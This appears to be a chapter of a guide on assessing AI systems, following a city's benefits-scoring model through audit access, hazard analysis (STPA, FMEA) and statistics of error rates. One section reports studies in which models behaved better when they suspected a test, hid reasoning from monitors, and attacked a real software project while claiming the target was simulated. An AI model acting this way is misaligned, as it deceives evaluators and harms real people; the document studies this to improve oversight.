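The weakness of relying on a provider's documents is that the provider writes them and chooses what to measure. The EU's AI Act will help somewhat once its postponed rules for high-risk systems apply. Article 13 requires providers to give deployers instructions for use that include the system's level of accuracy. The more detailed technical file under Article 11 is meant for the authorities, so a city that wants it should negotiate access before signing the contract.

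### How much access does an auditor need?

Outside tests and a model card are roughly what independent auditors of the leading AI models had in January 2024, as far as the public knew. Casper and colleagues argue that this is too little for a rigorous audit. They distinguish levels of access by what the auditor can see and do:

| Access | What the auditor gets | A use on the benefits model |
|---|---|---|
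| Black-box | Can submit inputs and see outputs | Run paired tests |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an output | See how close an application came to being flagged |
| White-box | The weights and internal activity, and the ability to retrain the model | Search for hidden information about birthplace |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data, details of use, internal test results | Check how caseworkers labelled the old files |

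They argue, in part, that a finite number of queries can reveal a failure but cannot rule out failures without further assumptions. Black-box results also depend on which queries the auditor chose, and a developer who knows the test can correct the outputs on the test cases without fixing the underlying fault. The auditor also cannot examine the parts of a system separately. If a filter blocks a chatbot's harmful answers, an auditor testing from outside cannot see what the model would produce if the filter failed.

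An auditor who has the model's weights can search for failures much more efficiently. The auditor can use them to calculate the *gradient*, which gives the direction and rate of change in the output when each input changes slightly, and follow it towards an input that makes the model fail, instead of guessing. This works best on images. Text is harder because a word cannot change by a small amount, but white-box methods still find gibberish inputs that make the model fail and that a human tester would be very unlikely to try.

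Access to the model's internal activity could also help with the birthplace problem. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter its users' political views. An auditor can train a small program, called a *probe*, to predict a user's politics from the chatbot's internal activity. If the predictions are no better than chance, that is stronger evidence against this kind of flattery than any number of sample conversations. The city's auditor could likewise train a probe to predict applicants' birthplaces from the retrained model's internal activity. Accurate predictions would show that the information is present, though not that the model uses it, and inaccurate ones might only mean that the probe was too simple.

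*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, because it gives concrete evidence about the particular system, works for every type of model, and carries fewer risks than deeper access. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs more, so it conflicts only partly with Casper and colleagues, who want deeper access when the stakes call for more scrutiny. According to Casper and colleagues, Google told the EU in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, a claim they call unsubstantiated.

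The more serious objections concern leaks. A copied model could cost the developer its trade secrets, and if the model has dangerous abilities, a leak could put the public at risk. Casper and colleagues suggest several safeguards:

- The auditor can send analyses to run on the developer's servers, so that the weights never leave. In one version, the auditor writes and debugs the tests on a mock model and mock data first.
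- The auditor can work in a secure room at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities on site with more than 300 inspectors.
- Law and contracts can bind AI auditors to confidentiality and independence, as they already bind financial auditors.

They argue that such measures could make auditors no riskier than the developer's own employees, whom competitors regularly try to recruit. This argument is plausible but rests on comparisons with other industries. They also acknowledge that nobody has yet designed a remote interface that is comprehensive, flexible and secure. Some combinations of answers would let an auditor reconstruct the weights, so someone would have to rule on disputed requests.

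How much of this the city needs depends on the model. Most of the evidence for white-box methods comes from large image and language models. For a scoring model trained on old case files, the files and an hour with the person who prepared them are probably more useful than the model's weights. The files are also easier to share, since many came from cities like this one, though the applicants' privacy needs protecting.

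### From evidence to an argument

The city could now have a paired test, a set of attributions, a model card and interview notes, and still not know whether to use the model. The AI Assessment Catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, is a method for combining such evidence. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz et al., 2023; German version 2021) divides trustworthiness into six dimensions: fairness; autonomy and control; transparency; reliability; safety and security; and data protection.

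The assessor starts with a profile of the system and then judges, for each dimension, how much protection the application needs. Where the need is significant, the assessor analyses the risks, sets objectives, chooses criteria for meeting them, and records the measures taken in the data, the model, the surrounding software and daily operation. The assessor then makes an overall judgement for each area of risk, summarises the results for the dimension, and finally assesses the system across all six dimensions.

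For the benefits model, one fairness objective might be that birthplace should not affect who gets investigated. The city could set the criterion that birthplace changes the outcome in fewer than 1 per cent of paired tests. The model fails at 5 per cent, so the provider deletes the question about birthplace, retrains the model, and passes at zero. The criterion, however, covers only the direct use of birthplace, while the objective is broader. A reviewer could insist on a second criterion for the gap between the groups, but the catalogue relies on the assessor to choose good criteria, and a city in a hurry could stop at the first criterion.

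In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) applied the catalogue to software that recognises emotions in faces. The software came from an art installation in which a film changes with the viewer's expression. An earlier assessment had found faults, but they could not be fixed because nobody was developing the original program any longer. Autischer and colleagues therefore rebuilt the program, matching its documented behaviour as closely as they could, and assessed and improved the copy.

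The rebuilt model chose the right one of four emotions about 54 per cent of the time, in line with the documentation. Testing then showed that its confidence was only about 27 per cent, compared with 25 per cent if it had rated all four emotions equally likely. The documentation had not mentioned this low confidence. The training images also had no information on age, sex or race, so nobody could have checked the model for fairness. After changes to the data, design and training, accuracy rose to 68 per cent and confidence to 79 per cent, and Autischer and colleagues concluded that the model met the catalogue's requirements for reliability and fairness.

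The study is good evidence that documents can leave out important things and that a structured list of questions helps to find them. Its conclusion about the finished model is less convincing. The old model was right twice as often as its confidence implied, while the new one is more confident than it is accurate, so the higher confidence does not clearly make it more reliable. Accuracy was 46 per cent for people aged 70 and over, compared with more than 68 per cent for younger groups. Autischer and colleagues left that gap because they could not find more images of older people, who were not the installation's main audience. They say it would need to be fixed for other uses. Another AI program guessed most of the labels for age, sex and race.

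The assessment covered only two of the six dimensions, leaving out others with the same medium level of risk for lack of time. The people who built the model also assessed it themselves. They state that passing does not mean that the model complies with the AI Act, because the catalogue is not a harmonised standard.

### Reading the model after all

Researchers in *interpretability* try to overcome complexity directly by working out what happens inside a model. If they fully succeeded, an assessor could search a large model for faults much as a security analyst reads a server's settings. For now, that prospect has become more distant. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's team used to aim for a full account of a model's mechanisms, by breaking the model into understandable parts and describing how they interact. Over the past year, the team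 has turned to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team had made a year earlier.

Anthropic's team has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. The company already uses them in monitors for its deployed models, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. An assessor can therefore use interpretability as supporting evidence, to find suspicious patterns that other tests can then confirm.

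Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and assessors have relied on reading it. This method may be getting less reliable, so the need for other methods is growing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down the steps, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of an earlier model.

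Advanced models may also recognise an outside test and behave differently in it. This possibility makes it hard to maintain, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* does, that the results of black-box audits are guaranteed to be faithful to how a system would behave in practice. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) replayed a test in which a model had attacked a real software project, and found that newer models attacked less but more often said that they were being tested. Their better behaviour may therefore not carry over to real use.

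A model can also be wrong about whether it is being tested. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a technical report on the same incident, found that the model often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The report recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test deserves less weight.

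The benefits model doesn't have this problem, because it gives a form the same score whoever submits it. If the city added a chatbot to answer applicants' questions, the assessor would have to allow for the problem, for example by comparing a sample of real conversations with the test results.

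## How can hazards be found by analysing the whole system around the model?

When the city wrongly stops a payment, several steps follow the model's score. A caseworker opens a file, the city sends a letter, the next payment run leaves out the applicant, and an appeals office may eventually restore her payments. An assessor can learn how these steps work by reading the city's procedures and talking to its staff, even if nobody can interpret the model.

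Safety engineers have methods for this kind of study because some accidents happen without anything breaking. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, which had to switch off its engines as soon as it touched down. Sensors in the legs were meant to detect the touchdown, but they also gave false signals when the legs unfolded during the descent. Engineers could have expected this, but the software's requirements didn't mention it. The software treated the false signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

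The handbook sets out System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a four-step method for finding such problems in advance. It examines who or what controls each part of a system and how that control could lead to harm.

### Step 1: losses and hazards

The assessor first lists the *losses*, which can be anything of value that the people concerned are unwilling to lose. Leveson and Thomas include deaths and injuries, but also damage to property, loss of reputation and leaks of sensitive information. The city's list might start with two:

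- **L1:** An applicant loses her home or goes without necessities.
- **L2:** The city pays out money that it does not owe.

A *hazard* is a state of the system that, in bad enough conditions, leads to a loss. The assessor writes down two of these as well:

- **H1:** An entitled applicant has not received her payment when her rent is due (leads to L1).
- **H2:** The city is paying someone who is not entitled (leads to L2).

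For H1, conditions would be bad enough if the applicant had no savings and an impatient landlord. The city controls neither of these, but it controls whether the payment arrives. "The model flags a correct application" does not belong on the list of hazards, because a hazard describes the whole system and the model is only one part of it. Leveson and Thomas warn that naming a single part at this stage makes it easy to overlook other causes.

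Reversing each hazard gives a *constraint*, a condition that the system must meet. From H1, we get the constraint that entitled applicants must have their payment by the time the rent is due. If the system fails to meet it, a second constraint requires the city to notice that the payment is missing and make it before the applicant loses her home.

### Step 2: who controls what

Next, the assessor draws the *control structure*, a diagram of which parts of the system act on which others and what feedback they receive. The parts that act on others are called controllers, and each can be a person, an office or a program. Thomas's *STPA Introduction* (2024) describes each controller as having a representation of the current situation, built from feedback, and a way of choosing actions based on it. The lander's software chose the wrong action because its representation of the situation was wrong.

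| Controller | Acts on | Action | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Model | Trains it and sets the score that triggers a flag | Its own test results |
| Model | Caseworker | Flags an application | None |
| Caseworker | Payment system | Stops or restarts a payment | Confirmation on screen |
| Payment system | Applicant | Pays on the 28th of each month | Notice of failed transfers |
| Applicant | Appeals office | Files an appeal | A letter with the decision |
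| Appeals office | Caseworker | Orders a restart | None |

The table already shows some gaps. The provider never hears about successful appeals, so it cannot learn from them. The appeals office does not find out when the money arrives.

To place the model in the table, the assessor also has to check how people use it in practice as well as what its manual says. The city may describe it as a tool that advises caseworkers, but if its rules require them to stop every flagged payment, the flag is in effect the decision. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) describes the same situation with a Dutch system designed to warn doctors of blood poisoning in premature babies. The doctors officially make the decisions, but if a hospital requires them to follow the warnings, the system is controlling the doctors.

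### Step 3: unsafe control actions

An action can be unsafe in four standard ways. Someone fails to take it, takes it when it does harm, takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or keeps it up for too long or too short a time. The assessor goes through these four for every action in the control structure. Two of the city's actions give:

| Action | Not taken | Taken when harmful | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
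|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker stops a payment | A false claim continues to be paid (H2) | An entitled applicant gets nothing (H1) | The stop comes weeks before the letter explaining it (H1) | The stop stays in place after the investigation clears the applicant (H1) |
| Appeals office orders a restart | A successful appeal changes nothing (H1) | Payment resumes on a false claim (H2) | The order comes after the rent is due (H1) | A temporary payment ends before the final decision (H1) |

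An accuracy test covers only the entries in this table where a wrong flag leaves an entitled applicant with nothing or where the model misses a false claim. Most of the other entries could occur even with a very accurate model.

### Step 4: scenarios

Finally, the assessor works out how each unsafe action could happen. Suppose an applicant's rent is due on the 1st of each month. A caseworker stops her payment on 20 March, although her claim is correct. The letter reaches her on 25 March, and she appeals the same day. The appeals office has 21 days to decide and rules in her favour on 15 April, the last day allowed and two weeks after her rent was due. The caseworker restarts the payment that afternoon, but the payment system runs only once a month, so she doesn't get her money until 28 April.

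Leveson and Thomas ask for two kinds of scenario, and this case contains both. The first kind explains why someone takes an unsafe action. In this case, whoever set the 21-day deadline did not consider when rent is due. The second kind explains how a safe action can fail to work, as when the caseworker restarts the payment promptly but the money does not go out until the next payment run.

If the provider halved the number of wrong flags, from 700 to 350, each of those 350 people could still wait just as long. A faster appeals office would not be enough either, because a decision on 29 March would miss that month's payment run. The city could add extra payment runs, or continue to pay people while it investigates them. With payments of 800 euros a month and two-month investigations, continuing to pay would put at most 480,000 euros at risk on the 300 faulty applications. It would also prevent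 the 700 correct applicants from going without 1.12 million euros in total.

Late action is also a problem in very different systems. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to the use of AI agents inside a company that develops them. They found that delays in monitoring and intervention can make otherwise valid safeguards ineffective.

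### Over-reliance on the model

Caseworkers are supposed to catch the model's mistakes, but people tend to accept automated advice even when it is wrong. They may trust it too much, become less attentive because of it, or find it easier to agree. This *over-reliance*, or automation bias, is a hazard of the person and model combined. In STPA, it usually appears in the scenarios as a reason why a caseworker takes an unsafe action.

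Suppose a caseworker can confirm a flag with one click but must write a page to clear an applicant. In a busy week, some caseworkers will probably confirm flags they would have rejected with more time. If they wrongly confirm the flags on one in ten of the 700 correct applications, 70 people will still be without their benefit after the investigation ends.

The city's statistics would show 370 faulty applications among the 1,000 flagged instead of 300, so the model would seem more accurate because the caseworkers had deferred to it. If the provider then trained the next version on these files, that version would learn to give high scores to applications like the 70 correct ones that had been recorded as faulty.

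Testing the model alone would not reveal this problem. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon make the same point about the warning system for premature babies. An audit could find the system's accuracy and fairness acceptable, and a baby could still come to harm because a doctor trusted or misread an imperfect warning.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

*Failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), in use since the 1940s, starts from the parts of a system. The analyst lists what each part or step should do and how it could fail, then scores each failure from 1 to 10 on how severe its effect is, how often its cause occurs, and how hard the failure is to detect. The analyst multiplies the three scores to get a *risk priority number* and deals with the highest numbers first.

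One step in the city's process is sending the applicant a letter when her payment stops. This step fails if the letter goes to an old address. The effect is severe (8) because she will not know that she can appeal, the cause is fairly common (4), and the city rarely finds out (7), so the number is 8 × 4 × 7, or 224. A crash of the scoring server might get 3 × 4 × 1, or 12. By these numbers, the city should fix its address records first, which seems right.

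But FMEA would probably miss the late appeal, because the appeals office did its job, which was to decide within 21 days. An analyst could define the job as "decide before the rent is due", but would have to think of the rent first. Leveson and Thomas argue that analysing parts separately works only if they behave the same way alone as they do together, and if feedback between them does not matter. Neither condition holds when the caseworker defers to the model. Carlucci and colleagues decided against FMEA for a similar reason.

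Multiplying the scores can also rank a minor problem above a serious one. A failure that could make someone homeless might score 10 × 2 × 2 = 40, while a frequent nuisance scores 4 × 5 × 4 = 80, so the city would deal with the nuisance first.

Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison, STPA found all the scenarios the traditional methods found and many more, at much lower cost. They developed STPA, so this claim needs independent support.

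### Trials on machine learning

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies for *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022). The participants' work involved the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The researchers explained FMEA and STPA in about five minutes each, using a car tyre and a surgical technique as examples, and asked participants how the methods might apply to systems they had assessed.

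The participants liked the structure of both methods. They found it hard to break a model into functions for FMEA, because a large model's functions have no clear boundaries. They also thought that FMEA gave little help with how people would use a system. STPA did better on this, but participants doubted that either method would work for a general-purpose model with no defined use. One product manager called the methods "so far from where our engineering culture is at". These were first impressions from people who were not safety engineers, so the study is better evidence about obstacles to adoption than about how well the methods work.

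In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) later used both FMEA and STPA to study tools that generate images from text. They held workshops with 15 artists from six countries and interviewed 8 people who developed, evaluated or managed such tools. They then analysed three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with safety filters, and a filmmaker's use of the finished tool. They identified more than 50 possible failures and hazards without needing details of the model.

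Both methods showed that a filter meant to remove non-English text could also remove new English words. Such words often come from marginalised groups, so the tool might handle the language of artists from those groups badly. Only STPA identified problems between teams, such as the responsible-AI team sending its filtering requirements to the product team too late. This fits Leveson and Thomas's claim that STPA finds more, but the results don't support their claim about effort, since analysing one stage took 10 to 12 hours with either method.

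The researchers compared the 50 possible hazards with published work, but nobody knows how many would occur in practice. None of the researchers had ten years' experience in safety engineering. The study shows that the methods produce plausible ideas, including some new ones, but it does not show how many real hazards the methods miss.

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon applied STPA to the warning system for premature babies, to an insulin pump that adjusts its own doses, and again to the image-generation case. They found that STPA's steps suit AI systems but need some additions, including scenarios in which a model changes after release. For example, a new version of the benefits model might flag 2,000 applications instead of 1,000. The control structure would look the same, but the appeals office could have twice as many cases and might no longer meet its deadline.

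In 2025, Thomas, Leveson and two colleagues at MIT applied STPA to the US Department of Veterans Affairs' health software, including systems that help clinicians make decisions. They found seven underlying weaknesses in how the department runs the software, including unused or delayed feedback, inadequate oversight, and clinical rules in the software that nobody was responsible for.

For the most advanced general-purpose models, the main evidence is a demonstration in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025). Mylius applied STPA to a published scenario and concluded that it can find causes that an unstructured analysis may miss. Mylius also notes that leading AI companies describe workshops and expert forecasts in their safety frameworks, but no systematic way of finding hazards. He recommends STPA to complement tests of the model and to check whether those tests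 cover enough.

### Information flow in a recruitment tool

An assessor can trace how information moves through a system as well as analysing how the system is controlled, as STPA does. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment*, describe an assessment of a recruitment tool that a municipality was considering. Their method, *information flow modelling*, represents a decision process as a network. The points are pieces of information, such as an interview answer or a score, and the arrows are the steps by which a person or program turns one piece into another.

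The assessor asks at each arrow what information is available and how the step could go wrong, then traces any error forward to the people it could affect. The network has no loops, which makes a single decision easy to trace, but the assessor would need STPA or a second diagram to analyse feedback, such as the benefits model being retrained on its own mistakes.

The recruitment tool interviews candidates by chat, scores each answer and adds up the scores to rank the candidates. The assessors used the provider's documents, a demonstration and four interviews, two of them with municipal employees who had once used the tool as candidates. They drew the network before looking at the provider's own risk assessment, so they could check that assessment for gaps.

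The tool translates each answer and scores it separately, which removes many clues to a candidate's background. In its tests, the provider detected no bias by gender or ethnicity in the most-used scoring models. In some cases, however, the provider used outside human assessors to do the scoring, and they read the whole interview and could pick up those clues. Neither recruiters nor candidates were told when this happened.

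Recruiters could read the individual answers but could not change a score or the ranking. With hundreds of candidates, accepting the list would take much less work than questioning it. The tool's design therefore encouraged recruiters to rely on it, although the provider stressed that they made the decisions.

Brännström and colleagues found that the provider's risk assessment focused too much on measurements of the model, such as accuracy and fairness, and too little on how people and the model reached decisions together. Neither the provider's tests nor its risk management fully dealt with the human scoring or over-reliance. The measurements may well have been sound, but they covered only some of the ways a candidate could get a score.

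The assessors also compared three ways for the municipality to use the tool:

- **As a first filter only.** Recruiters would still interview the remaining candidates by video, without using the score. This limits the effect of over-reliance, though recruiters might not look closely at the people the tool had filtered out.
- **Alongside the video interviews.** Recruiters would have more information but no rule for what to do when the score and their own judgement disagreed.
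- **In place of the video interviews.** Recruiters would choose from the tool's shortlist with little independent information, so its errors could fully affect who got the job.

The model is identical in all three, so a test of the model could not have told the municipality which to choose.

Three months later, the municipality had added checkpoints and record-keeping to its hiring process, and staff described the modelling as demanding but constructive. These findings are encouraging, but they come from follow-up interviews about one case and do not show that hiring became fairer. Brännström also co-owns the firm that carried out the assessment.

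### Analysts, time and missing probabilities

All these methods depend heavily on the analyst. An assessor who treats the applicant's rent as outside the city's concern will never find the late appeal. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts would plausibly have drawn different control structures and found different hazards. They argue that the methods record such judgements, so others can challenge them. For example, a reader can tell from the list of losses in their own study that they took the developer's point of view, which they admit appears to understate the stakes.

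To reduce the dependence on one person, several analysts with different backgrounds can work separately and compare their lists, as Rismani, Dobbe and Moon suggest. The city could ask a caseworker and a housing adviser to do this, and the adviser would probably think of the rent. Thomas's *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (2025) also offers a more formal way to write scenarios, which is meant to help beginners who get stuck and to make gaps easier to find.

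The time required seems reasonable for a system that can stop people's income. At 10 to 12 hours per analysis, the city could study three stages in about a week, plus time for interviews. Large systems take longer. According to Mylius, two engineers spent five months working part-time on a Google pilot of STPA, and Google judged that knowing about the defects they found earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The time is harder to justify for a company that changes its product every few weeks, because it has to revise the analysis after each important change.

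The lack of probabilities is a more serious limitation. Leveson and Thomas left them out deliberately, arguing that software and people do not fail at random as worn parts do, so a calculated failure rate would be misleading. But a city with 60 scenarios and money to fix only ten needs a way to rank them. It can start with those that lead to the worst losses, as the handbook suggests, but that does not separate a common cause of eviction from a very rare one.

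The city can identify some hazards without estimating a probability. The calendar shows that if the appeals office uses its full 21 days, even an applicant who appeals at once will miss a payment, unless the stop falls within a few days of the last payment run. The city does need to measure over-reliance on the flags, which it could do by giving 100 flagged files to a second group of caseworkers without telling them about the flags. If the first group, which saw the flags, judges 37 applications faulty and the second judges 30 faulty, a senior colleague can check the files on which they disagree to see how many people the flag put at risk.

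## How is uncertainty in a model's outputs turned into a likelihood of harm?

The city now has a list of ways applicants could lose their payments, but no probabilities. Wrong flags are common enough that the city can measure how likely they are. It tests the model on applications for which the city already knows the correct answers, calculates an error rate, and applies that rate to the people whose applications the model will score. The resulting estimate has two sources of uncertainty, and more testing reduces only one of them.

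### Randomness and ignorance

Even if the city knew for certain that the model flags 7.4 per cent of correct applications, it could not predict exactly how many payments it would wrongly stop next week. About 183 correct applications arrive in a week, so the average would be 13 or 14, but in most weeks the number would fall between 7 and 20 because different people apply each week. Testing cannot remove this variation, so the city can only prepare for it, for example by having enough staff to deal with 20 urgent appeals.

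In practice, the city does not know that the rate is 7.4 per cent, but it can reduce this ignorance by checking more applications. In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) call the ignorance *epistemic uncertainty* and the randomness *stochastic uncertainty*. They recommend reporting both, so that a decision-maker can tell whether gathering more information is worthwhile.

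Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati argue in *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty* that a single probability suits a game with fair dice but is hard to justify for AI systems, because they are often new and work in complicated settings. They argue that giving a range is often more honest. Some harms have no test data, so even a range is hard to defend for them.

### From an error rate to a number of people

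Zanotti and colleagues borrow from disaster planning a way to break down risk. For an earthquake, planners consider the earthquake, the people and buildings exposed to it, and how vulnerable they are. For the benefits model, the source of harm is the wrong flag, and the people exposed to it are the 9,500 applicants with correct forms. At a wrong-flag rate of 7.4 per cent, about 700 of them lose their payments during an investigation. If 30 per cent of those have no savings, 210 people cannot pay their rent. If the city's housing adviser can only estimate the share at 20 to 40 per cent, between 140 and 280 people cannot pay.

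The calculation goes wrong if the assessor applies a rate to the wrong group. The same 700 wrongly flagged people are 7 per cent of all applicants, 7.4 per cent of those with correct forms, and 70 per cent of those flagged. A provider may prefer to quote the model's accuracy, which is 91 per cent here (9,100 of the 10,000 applications), although a model that never flagged anyone would be 95 per cent accurate.

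### How much can a small pilot establish?

Before buying the model, the city runs a pilot. Caseworkers investigate 100 flagged applications and find errors in 30. Another 100 might have given 25 or 36, so the city calculates a *confidence interval*, a range of true rates compatible with the result. The 95 per cent interval for 30 out of 100 runs from about 22 to 40 per cent. If the model flags 1,000 applications a year, the city would wrongly stop about 600 to 780 payments.

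The "95 per cent" means that if the city repeated the pilot many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true rate. A larger pilot narrows the interval, but slowly. With 120 correct flags out of 400, the interval is 26 to 35 per cent, so checking four times as many flags only halves the width.

Many evaluators use a simpler textbook formula, *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the measured rate and *n* the number of tests. For the pilot it gives 21 to 39 per cent, which is close enough to the 22 to 40 per cent above. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, show that the formula fails on small tests of language models. In simulated tests with known true rates and 100 questions, its 95 per cent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 per cent of the time, and it did worse with fewer questions. If a model makes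 no errors, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the true rate is known exactly. The paper recommends either a Bayesian interval or the one Edwin Wilson published in 1927, which is the one used for the pilot above.

### When a test finds no failures

Suppose the city also wants a language model to write the letters that tell applicants how to appeal. A letter with the wrong deadline could make someone miss their chance to appeal. The city checks one letter from each of 1,000 unrelated cases and finds no wrong deadlines.

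If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that all 1,000 letters are right is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. A model with a failure rate of 0.3 per cent would therefore have about a 5 per cent chance of passing this test, so the city cannot rule out that rate with 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, about 30 in every 10,000 letters would give the wrong deadline.

When no test fails, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate. Drug regulators expect companies to use this *rule of three* for side effects that no patient had in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The rule also works for subgroups. If only 50 of the test letters were in Turkish, the limit for Turkish letters would be 3/50, or 6 per cent.

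*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same reasoning to sets of requests that testers use to provoke harmful answers from a model. A model that gives no harmful answers to 520 requests could still have a harmful-answer rate of 0.57 per cent. If the true rate is 0.1 per cent, testers using a set of 313 requests will find no harmful answers 73 per cent of the time. They would need about 3,000 requests to reduce the chance of finding none to below 5 per cent, and the largest set in the review has 2,100. These rates apply only to requests like those in the test. Ordinary users ask for other things, so the rate in everyday use could be quite different.

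The upper limit is easier to act on if someone has already decided what failure rate is acceptable. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes that a public authority set a maximum acceptable failure rate before testing and certify a system only if the upper limit from the tests does not exceed it. If the authority allowed 0.1 per cent, the letter-writing model would not qualify after 1,000 tests without a failure, but would after 3,000. The paper treats the acceptable rate as a normative choice and compares it with aviation's figure of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, confirming that figure through testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, so direct counting is practical only for fairly modest safety targets.

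### What the overall rate hides

The city can also split the 9,500 correct applications by whether the applicant moved house in the past year:

| | Correct applications | Wrongly flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved in the past year | 1,900 | 280 | 14.7% |
| Did not move | 7,600 | 420 | 5.5% |
| Total | 9,500 | 700 | 7.4% |

If movers were wrongly flagged at the same rate as everyone else, 105 of them would lose their payments instead of 280. The overall rate does not show this difference because movers are only a fifth of the total. The overall rate can even fall while movers become worse off. For example, a new version that wrongly flagged 320 movers and 340 others would lower it to 6.9 per cent.

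Each group's rate needs its own confidence interval. Suppose the city has only a random sample of 475 correct applications, in which the model flagged 14 of 95 movers and 21 of 380 others. The intervals are 9 to 23 per cent for the movers and 4 to 8 per cent for the others, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If another group has ten people in the sample and the model wrongly flagged one of them, the interval is 2 to 40 per cent. The city would have to check more applications from that group to get a useful estimate of its rate.

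Knowing the rates exactly is not enough to decide whether the difference between the groups is too large. Under a rule of thumb in US employment practice, a group suffers *disparate impact* if its selection rate is less than 80 per cent of the rate for the most successful group. Among correct applications, 85.3 per cent of those from movers go through without an investigation, compared with 94.5 per cent of those from other applicants. The ratio of these rates is 0.90, so the model passes. But movers are 2.7 times as likely to have a payment wrongly stopped, which would probably alarm a city that looked at that ratio instead.

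Wilson and colleagues found the same difficulty in research on hiring software. Of the 28 sets of fairness results they examined, 21 gave single figures with no indication of how much they might vary. They then reanalysed an experiment in which language models ranked equally qualified CVs under different names. For one model choosing 50 candidates, they compared the selection rates of white men and Black men. The lower rate was on average 76 per cent of the higher one, with a confidence interval of 75.9 to 76.8 per cent, but in individual rankings this ratio varied from 4 to 100 per cent.

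Under the 80 per cent rule, 55 per cent of the rankings counted as discriminatory, but only 21 per cent did under a two-thirds threshold, which Wilson and colleagues based on statistical significance. They suggest giving the probability of harm as a range that covers both results, from about 20 to 57 per cent. They rate the underlying knowledge as weak, partly because the experiment involved no human recruiters.

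The reanalysis shows that a huge data set can leave the likelihood of harm very uncertain. But it seems odd to treat the choice of threshold as a matter of ignorance, since no further data on CV rankings would reveal the right one. A reader would learn more from the two percentages, each with its threshold, than from one wide range.

### Calibration

Many models give a probability with each output. A model is *calibrated* if these probabilities match what happens, so that about 40 per cent of the applications it scores at 40 per cent really do contain errors. The city can check this on the 1,000 flagged applications once caseworkers have investigated them:

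| Model's score | Average score | Applications | Errors expected | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30–50% | 40% | 600 | 240 | 120 (20%) |
| 50–70% | 60% | 300 | 180 | 120 (40%) |
| Over 70% | 80% | 100 | 80 | 60 (60%) |
| Total | | 1,000 | 500 | 300 (30%) |

The model ranks the applications sensibly, but its scores are 20 points too high. Suppose the city decides to stop payments only where an error is more likely than not. If it trusts the scores, it stops 400 payments, 220 of them wrongly. If it first subtracts 20 points from each score, it applies the rule as intended and stops 100 payments, 40 of them wrongly, but it catches only 60 errors instead of 180.

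Calibration alone does not make a model useful. A model that gave every application a score of 5 per cent would be perfectly calibrated, since 500 of the 10,000 contain errors, but it would not help to find them. A model can also be calibrated overall and wrong about particular groups. Suppose 200 of the 600 applications in the lowest band come from movers, and 20 of those contain errors, while 100 of the 400 from other people do. The corrected score of 20 per cent is right for the whole band, but the true figure is 10 per cent for movers and 25 per cent for the others.

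The provider could calibrate the scores separately for each group, but this would not equalise the groups' error rates. If movers' forms contain errors at a different rate from other people's, an imperfect model whose flags are equally reliable in both groups cannot also have both the same rate of wrong flags and the same rate of missed errors across the groups. The city has to choose which kind of equality matters more.

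### Repeated runs of a language model

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can produce different answers. Even so, running one test case ten times is not equivalent to testing ten different cases, because the model may make the same mistake in every run. Suppose the city had only 100 cases for its letter-writing model and ran each one ten times, producing 1,000 letters. If the model mishandles cases with two overlapping deadlines, it will probably do so every time, but the reruns will not reveal the problem if none of the 100 cases has overlapping deadlines.

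Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured how little reruns add. They had seven language models judge whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer, with ten runs per item. If ρ is the correlation between two runs on the same item, then *N* runs are worth

*N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)*

independent ones. On the part of the test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten runs were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent judgements. Even an unlimited number of runs would have been worth no more than two.

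In the extreme case where the reruns always agree, the city's 1,000 letters provide only as much evidence as 100 independent tests. The upper limit on the failure rate then rises from 0.3 per cent to 3 per cent, or from 30 wrong deadlines in 10,000 letters to 300.

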